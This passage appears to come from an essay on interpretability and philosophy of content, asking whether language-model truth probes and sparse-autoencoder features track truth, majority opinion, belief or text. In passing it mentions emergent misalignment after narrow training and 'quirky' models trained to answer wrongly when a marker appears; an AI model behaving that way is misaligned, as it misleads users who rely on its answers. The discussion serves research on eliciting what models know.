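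Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels, in the hope of a method that would work even where people do not know the answer. They completed each question with both "Yes" and "No", and trained a probe to assign probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions. For each question, the probe's loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

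The first term is 0 if the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 50% for everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy remained above 80%. This suggests that the probe was not just reading the answer the model was about to give. However, many of the questions were about a passage in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive. The correct answers to these questions depended on the text itself, so the results give little evidence about whether the model tracks facts about the world.

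Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss does not favour truth. Let h be any property that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is [h − h]², which is 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. Common opinion therefore minimises the loss just as truth does, and so do values assigned by tossing a coin for each question. Which property a probe finds depends on other things, such as which one is most prominent in the activations.

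Their experiments showed that this matters in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The accuracy of the unsupervised probes on the reviews fell to chance, and many instead detected the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. When the prompts described her position only in general terms, almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method still learned her opinion on the relevant items.

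The prompt with Alice's explicit opinions included the claim that everyone agreed with her and copied her answers, which may have made her opinions unusually prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also plotted the activations and found two main groups divided by Alice's opinion, each containing smaller groups divided by the review. The activations therefore carried information about both, but the probes had picked out Alice's opinion instead of the review.

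Truth probes might instead detect likelihood, meaning how probable a sentence is as a piece of writing. Negations can help separate the two, because "Paris is not in Japan" is true but people rarely write it. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared affirmative and negated statements about cities. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, the direction that separated true from false seemed to differ between the two kinds of statement. The model may have several truth features, or the directions may have mixed truth with something like likelihood, whose relation to truth changes when a sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark also tried to test whether a model uses such a direction, by changing the model's activations while it judged statements true or false.

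Questions that people often get wrong provide better evidence. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to find activations associated with truthful answers, then raised those activations while the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reports that accuracy rose from 36% to 65%. The model evidently had information that could separate the truth from common mistakes. But that information might concern how careful writers answer such questions, because careful writers also avoid the mistakes.

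*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to give wrong answers when the context contains a particular marker. Researchers can train a probe on contexts where such a model answers correctly, then test whether the probe still identifies the truth in contexts where the model answers incorrectly. A probe that passed this test would be tracking more than the model's upcoming answer. But it could still be tracking what most people would say, if most people would answer correctly in both contexts.

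### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to the early failures by proposing four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings respect logic and survive rephrasing, so a high reading for "Paris is in France" goes with a low one for its negation.
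- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations works for every subject.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output, much as Harding requires for linguistic properties.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria to current language models, using linear probes on both the main activations and single attention heads. They found that large models did well on accuracy and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, but that coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions consistent across topics. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this consistency, and Marks and Tegmark's results had called it into question.

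These results are good evidence that large models have something like beliefs, but a feature that represents common opinion might produce similar results. Common opinion is right about most settled facts. People have opinions on every subject, and those who accept a statement usually reject its negation. Their opinions are also often useful to a model that predicts their writing.

Coherence might still help to separate truth from majority opinion. Suppose a third of people accept both A and B, a third accept only A, and a third accept only B. Then two thirds accept each statement, but only one third accept "A and B". A feature for majority opinion should be high for A and for B but low for the conjunction, and this pattern would be an error in a truth feature. Moderate coherence could result either from tracking majorities or from ordinary errors, and only a test on statements like these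 would distinguish the two explanations. Even then, the feature might represent what one well-informed person would say, because one person's opinions can be perfectly coherent.

### Role-play

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had two models play ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. The larger model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each character, they collected 120 statements that the character would have believed and 120 that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible aether transmits light waves. All the statements are false by today's standards, so the two sets differ in whether the character would have believed them, not in whether they are true.

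They measured the effect with truth probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled the readings so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They retrained the probes for each model whose weights they had changed. They also had each model assert a false statement, and then checked whether it defended the statement when challenged and whether it reasoned from it later. These are the results for Llama:

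| Training | Change in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training uses a written account of a character's worldview to train the model more deeply. Emergent misalignment is general misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice. The figures for emergent misalignment are not strictly comparable with the rest, because they concern other false statements and the change in truth score is only for statements about historical atrocities.

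After training on 300 answers, the model gave the character's identity 98% of the time, but the probe's truth scores for the character's beliefs hardly changed. So the probe was not simply tracking what the current speaker would say. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, by contrast, the probe readings reversed on the topic under discussion.

Yet the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after this training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. If the probe responded only to truth, they should have scored close to 0. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to coherence or likelihood, and the characters' beliefs were plausible.

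Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate claims that people in each era believed from claims they rejected. The cosine between this probe's direction and the truth direction was −0.003, so the two are almost perpendicular. They take this as evidence that the truth probe was not just detecting what the character would say. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most pairs of directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. With 8,192 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.3 70B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√8,192, or 0.011.

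Perpendicular directions can also give correlated readings. If Σ is the covariance of the activations, the readings along two directions u and v have covariance

uᵀΣv,

which may be large even if uᵀv = 0. For example, two neurons correspond to perpendicular directions, but they may always fire together. To show that the model keeps truth and an era's opinions separate, one would also have to compare the readings on the same statements.

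A bigger limitation is that opinions have changed since Darwin's time. Recent writing overwhelmingly treats the aether as a discarded theory, so a feature that tracked today's consensus would give much the same results as one that tracked truth.

### Invented worlds

Researchers can separate truth from what people currently write by changing the text a model is trained on. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) created four collections of about 12,000 documents each on why people use AI assistants. In the first, most users want to help others; in the second, to exploit them; in the third, to pursue legitimate interests of their own; and in the fourth, just to finish a task. All four came from the same 1,625 scenarios, so they differed mainly in the motives they described. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on each collection.

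The truth direction came from the original model, using a method from *Truth is Universal* (2024) that includes negated statements. The statements used to find it were about cities and Spanish translations, and were unrelated to AI users. Yet in each copy, the direction gave higher readings to the claims in that copy's own documents than to the competing claims, and this held when the claims were negated.

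People's real motives were the same for every copy, so the documents alone must have changed the readings. A perfect truth detector would have given the same readings in every copy. However, a reader with no other source of information would also believe false reports that were consistent. The four collections make incompatible claims about what most users want, so at least three of them are wrong. If the direction represents truth, at least three copies misrepresent false claims as true, whereas all four may be correct if it represents what the training documents say.

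Another result favours the view that the models track documents. When the copies received a system message stating that their training had included false information, their estimates of users' motives changed but still differed in the direction of their training. A system that tracked the truth as closely as its evidence allowed should have discounted the documents heavily. However, this result concerns the models' answers, and the truth direction might behave differently.

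A truth probe may also track something about the model's own answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, and kept the probe fixed while a user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer, on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model still got wrong after the user asked again. The probe therefore seemed to track how firmly the model kept to an answer. This finding had some support in one other model but did not hold on new questions in four more, so it may not be general.

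### What prediction rewards

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model trained only to predict text could still track truth, because doing so could help it predict. In their view, critics who say this is impossible confuse what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps them reproduce.

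Representing truth could help by saving space. Suppose a model has to predict what ten groups of writers say about the 1,000 statements. Storing each group's opinions separately takes 10,000 entries. If every group is right about the same 900 statements, and eight of the ten are wrong about each of the other 100, the model could instead store the truth once and list the exceptions, which takes 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 entries.

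However, a model could use even fewer entries by storing the majority opinion, which needs only 1,000 + 200 = 1,200. If the groups made different mistakes, so that most of them were right about every statement, storing the truth would take the same number of entries as storing the majority opinion. The need to store many opinions compactly therefore favours a common default, but it does not favour truth over majority opinion where most people share a mistake.

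Representing truth is more useful than representing what humans would say when a text depends on what happened and not just on what the writer thinks. Some bats find fruit partly by sight, though many people say that bats are blind. A model that represented bats' use of sight could better predict a zoologist's field notes, including notes on behaviour that nobody had described before. Speakers' beliefs matter more in arguments, interviews and fiction. Someone who believes the earth is flat, for example, will go on to describe its edge. Pretraining data includes all these kinds of writing, so tracking both truth and speakers' beliefs helps a model predict it.

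There is some evidence that models represent what a person believes separately from what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes on single attention heads in Mistral-7B, using stories where a character's belief might be true or false. Probes on certain heads predicted with more than 75% accuracy whether a belief was right from the character's point of view or from that of an all-knowing observer. More heads carried the observer's view than the character's. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) reports similar representations in 12 models but finds them sensitive to the wording of prompts.

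*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* proposes that truth and belief may share a vehicle. In experiments on three models, the same part of the activations seemed to hold the answer whether the question was about reality or about a character's belief, while a separate mechanism selected which of the two to retrieve. Transferring this part from one kind of question to the other moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way. If this preliminary finding holds up, some features may represent truth on one occasion and belief on another, and a probe trained on only one kind of question would miss the difference.

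### A result that would settle it

Researchers could test what a feature tracks by inventing a town, like the one with simulated weather, because they would know the truth about it without relying on common opinion. The training documents could include interviews in which residents say whether each well is safe, and medical records of the people who drank from it. The residents' statements would match the records for most wells, as what people say usually matches the facts, but differ for enough wells to make the test fair.

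For the statement "This well is safe", the feature should then behave as follows:

| People who drink from the well | Most residents call it | If the feature tracks truth | If it tracks opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay healthy | safe | high | high |
| stay healthy | unsafe | high | low |
| fall ill | safe | low | high |
| fall ill | unsafe | low | low |

Researchers would also have to intervene on the feature to check that the model uses it accordingly. They could turn it up for a well that makes people ill and that residents already call unsafe. If the feature represents truth, the model should become more likely to predict that the next drinker will stay healthy. Its prediction of what residents will say should change much less, because they have already given their opinion. If the feature represents opinion, the prediction about what residents will say should change much more than the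 prediction about health. If both predictions changed equally, researchers would need to make the further edits that Fodor's theory requires, to see whether one effect depends on the other.

If a feature passed these tests for truth on many invented facts, and also during role-play, it would be hard to argue that it merely represented common opinion. It might still represent what a careful person would conclude from all the documents. To distinguish that possibility from representing truth, the researchers would have to make the medical records misleading too, for instance by listing the well as the cause of an illness that came from spoiled food. But if no document hinted at the real cause, the model could not track it either.

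## Features with nothing in the world to cause them

Some features have labels such as "Santa Claus" or "unicorn", but no document could connect a feature to something that does not exist. Logical and mathematical contents raise a similar difficulty, because negation and addition are abstract functions, which cannot cause anything. If a feature's content must be one of its causes, none of these features can have the content that its label suggests.

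### The standard replies

Causal theorists usually answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that conditions like Fodor's are sufficient for content but not necessary, so a state could mean "plus" for another reason. This is reasonable for addition, since nobody expected an abstract function to cause anything, but it looks like special pleading when applied to unicorns, which would be ordinary physical causes if they existed.

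Fodor's laws connect properties, so one of them might link unicorns with a state even though there are no unicorns. This doesn't help with Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, because Vulcan would be an individual, not a property. Appealing to such laws also conflicts with Fodor's own requirement, from 1990, that whatever a state is about must actually have caused it at some time. In a text-trained model, even the law about unicorns is doubtful. If somebody discovered unicorns, zoologists' reports would probably activate the model's unicorn feature, but only because they used the same words as stories about unicorns, so by Fodor's test the stories would be the more basic cause.

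Another reply is that the thought of a unicorn is built from simpler ones, of a horse, a horn and the relation between them, each of which has real causes. This is convincing as an account of people's thoughts, but a sparse autoencoder may find a single direction for unicorns in a network, and researchers would have to show that the model uses it as shorthand for the combination. The network would also have to represent the relation, because features for horses and horns would both fire on a passage about a huntsman on horseback blowing his horn. For Vulcan, the reply gives a description, such as "the planet that disturbs Mercury's orbit". But people can refer to something that their descriptions don't fit, as Luke did with Peano.

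### Contents that come from a role

The usual proposal for logical contents is that a state means "not" because of its role in inference. A feature that fires on the word "not" has an ordinary cause, and it may represent that the sentence contains a negation. If so, firing on "knot" would be an error. But representing that a negation is present is different from negating. To identify the part of a network that negates, researchers would have to show that it reverses the effect of the rest of the sentence, so that removing it makes the model treat "she does not own a dog" as if she owned one.

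A role determines some of these contents better than others. If one swaps the numbers that stand for true and false, negation stays negation, but "and" becomes "or", as with Shagrir's gate. A network that adds can also count as multiplying.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for features that support an operation regardless of the words it applies to. In one task, they gave Google's Gemma-2-2B rules with invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The invented words refer to nothing in the world, so the model could get the answer only from the prompt. With one type of autoencoder, 22 features were active on at least 90% of the examples. Removing all 22 reduced accuracy from 100% to 47%, while removing 22 others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at about 96% on average. The 22 features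 help the model apply the rule. A causal theory could say that they represent the format the prompts share, but that would leave out this contribution.

Some uses of "or" may have a similar explanation. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) examines why a speaker might name France twice in a list like the one in its title. Most people repeated it if an earlier sentence had linked the two mentions to different plans, such as studying philosophy and studying mathematics. Larger language models did the same. When the researchers copied the activations for one mention of a repeated word into an ambiguous position, the model became more likely to continue with the plan that belonged to that mention. This explains how models handle the sentence without requiring anything in the world that causes "or", although the researchers intervened on the nouns.

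Explaining a state's content by its role creates a problem for causal theories even if the explanation works. Feature D also has a role, since it helps predict words. If role alone can make a state mean "not", a causal theorist has to explain why role doesn't also determine what D means.

### Writing about Santa Claus

Unlike a person, who can meet dogs but not Santa Claus, a text-trained model encounters both only through what people write. That writing causes a Santa feature to develop and fire in the same way as a dog feature, although only the writing about dogs can be traced back to real dogs.

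The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and later that of Vulcan from irregularities in Mercury's. Observers found Neptune but not Vulcan. Suppose researchers trained a model only on these two predictions and discussions of them, leaving out every later observation. The model's features for the two planets could be alike in every way that a probe or an intervention can measure. Yet only the Neptune feature would have a causal chain leading back to its planet, because Neptune had pulled Uranus off its expected path.

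On one view, the Santa feature is about the stories. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* defends this view for human beliefs. Someone who thinks Santa Claus is green and furry will make bad predictions about what other people say, so there is mutual information between beliefs about Santa Claus and the cultural idea. Ryder's theory supports the view better. Dogs explain why "bark" and "leash" occur together in writing, and storytelling explains why "sleigh" and "chimney" do, so D could be about dogs while the Santa feature is about stories. But the stories exist, so if "Santa Claus" meant the stories, the sentence "Santa Claus does not exist" would be false.

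One could also say that the feature is about nothing. This avoids the false sentence, but then the features for Santa Claus, Vulcan and unicorns would not differ in content, even though they affect the output differently. One would have to distinguish them by their causes and effects alone, as Egan's theory proper does for every feature.

The third verdict is that the feature is about Santa Claus by a non-causal route, such as a description of a man who lives at the North Pole and delivers presents. The sentence is then true, because nobody fits the description. As Kripke noted, the name's causal chain may lead back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are not talking about him. However, a description needs contents for "man" and "presents", and a causal theory could supply these only if it had already explained how features represent things beyond the text.

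When a feature responds to the name of a fictional character, one possible answer is that it represents the stories about that character. For a model trained only to predict, this seems to me the best answer for the feature, but too convenient to accept as an account of what the name itself means.

 This is because the stories determine which words come next, whether or not anybody fits the description.

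### Being wrong in the same way every time

Empty names matter less if a theory can allow for states that are always wrong. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that causal and informational theories cannot easily allow for such states. Her main example supposes that nothing has the colours that people see. Colour experiences would then always be false, but they would still be useful. Someone who always sees the same car as red can find it in a car park, even if the car isn't red.

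Under these theories, a useful, stable and consistent mistake would count as correct, because it would occur in exactly the circumstances that fix content, such as those in which the state helped an animal's ancestors. If nothing is really coloured, colour experiences could be a mistake of this kind, but the theories imply that they correctly represent the way surfaces reflect light, because that reliably causes them. Fodor's theory has the same difficulty. On one reading, an experience represents redness only if surfaces would stop causing it if redness stopped causing it. But if there is no redness, it already causes nothing, and surfaces still cause the experience.

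Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, defends theories that explain content by what natural selection favoured, and argues that they allow for states that are usually wrong. Cockroaches run from puffs of air that rarely come from a predator, but the response evolved because a few did. A toad that grows up in a laboratory may snap at food pellets all its life and misrepresent every one. Artiga concedes that the theories exclude one case, in which a state represents one property but evolved because of another. He replies that this exclusion is no objection, because it only restates the theories.

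In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) accepts Artiga's point about the cockroach and now requires every use of the state to be false. She still insists that tracking theories should allow for such cases, because whether colours exist is a question about the world that a theory of content shouldn't settle in advance. Artiga replies that scientists often reason from a representation to what must once have existed. For example, critics of the view that people evolved to fear spiders object that only 0.1% of spider species are poisonous.

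A network could provide a clearer case, because researchers can choose its training text. *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English from before 1905. Many physicists then believed in the ether, the supposed carrier of light waves. Some had doubts, but suppose that no writer did, and that a model trained on their work had a feature E, labelled "ether", that fired on passages about starlight. No published work appears to describe such a feature. Even a few modern footnotes in the training text could spoil the case, and *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) lists leakage of later text among the main difficulties in building historical models.

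If E represents ether, it meets Mendelovici's conditions. Every claim that there is ether somewhere is false, and E fires consistently. It would also help the model predict words such as "medium" and "vibration", and training would never correct it. A causal theorist would say that E is really about light, or passages on light, and is therefore usually right.

Artiga's reply does not explain some mistakes the model could make. Suppose someone asks the model whether light reaches an observer faster if the observer moves towards its source. If E makes the model answer yes, as it would for sound in air, the content "ether" explains the mistake but "light" does not. A defender of the theory could explain it by E's connections to features for air and water, but that explanation appeals to E's role. The reply therefore keeps the theory consistent but does not show that "light" is the better label.

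### Features that researchers identify by their effects

Some features are easier to describe by what they make a model write than by what activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they used its weights to list the 20 tokens that it most directly promotes. The input score is the proportion of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly after the words "In my experience," and calculated

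(1 − r/|V|) p,

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in this quantity over its value without steering.

| Feature | Input score | Output score | Effect of turning it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary", layer 8 | 0.822 | 0.000005 | none at moderate strength, then endless repetition of "school" |
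| "hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.808 | fluent text that mentions hair |

An output score of 0.808 means a word for hair became about 81% probable. Among the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues sampled, high input scores occurred mostly in early layers and high output scores in later ones, and few features scored high on both.

An input score of 0 means that the tokens on which the "hair" feature fires most strongly are not words for hair, not that nothing causes it to fire. Those tokens might be the words that come just before "hair", such as "long" and "brown". On a theory based on covariation, the feature's content could then be "the next word is 'hair'", much as a barometer represents a storm that has not yet arrived. On a theory that counts only causes, the content would have to be about the earlier words.

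The feature might instead be an instruction to write "hair". If the next word is "dress", a prediction would be wrong, whereas an instruction would merely go unfulfilled. Pretraining corrects the model towards the word that a person wrote, which favours reading the feature as a prediction. When the model generates text, its own output becomes the next word, so the feature helps to make its prediction true. Later training that rewards answers people like makes the feature more like an instruction, because there is no existing text for it to match.

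Perhaps the "hair" feature both describes and instructs. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga discusses the common view that simple representations do both. He argues that adding this view to the core of teleosemantics implies that every representation does both. If so, calling the "hair" feature an instruction would not distinguish it from D.

Describing a feature by its effect on output can also be too narrow. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies representations by the words that a model is ready to produce, and presents evidence that the model also uses them for intermediate reasoning steps that it never writes down. Other features have no single effect on output. When Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in different contexts, the changes in the output rarely pointed in the same direction, and they were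 most scattered for features that support operations such as copying.

### How much of the inventory causal theories could cover

Any feature that fires on ordinary text has causes in that text, so causal theories could in principle assign a text condition to nearly every feature, though for many this would not be the most useful description. About 40% of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled had an output score of at least 0.01, and for some of these the effect may be more informative than the cause. Features for operations may be rarer. Hoang and colleagues found between 4 and 78 of them per task among about 65,000 features, but they used a strict criterion and only four tasks, so these figures do not estimate the total.

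Causal theories could assign conditions in the world to far fewer features. The candidates include features for dogs, rain and Paris, because the writing that activates them can be traced to real things, but not features for Santa Claus, the luminiferous ether, negation or the format of a prompt. Nobody appears to have counted the features of each kind in a model, and the count would depend on the autoencoder as well as the model.
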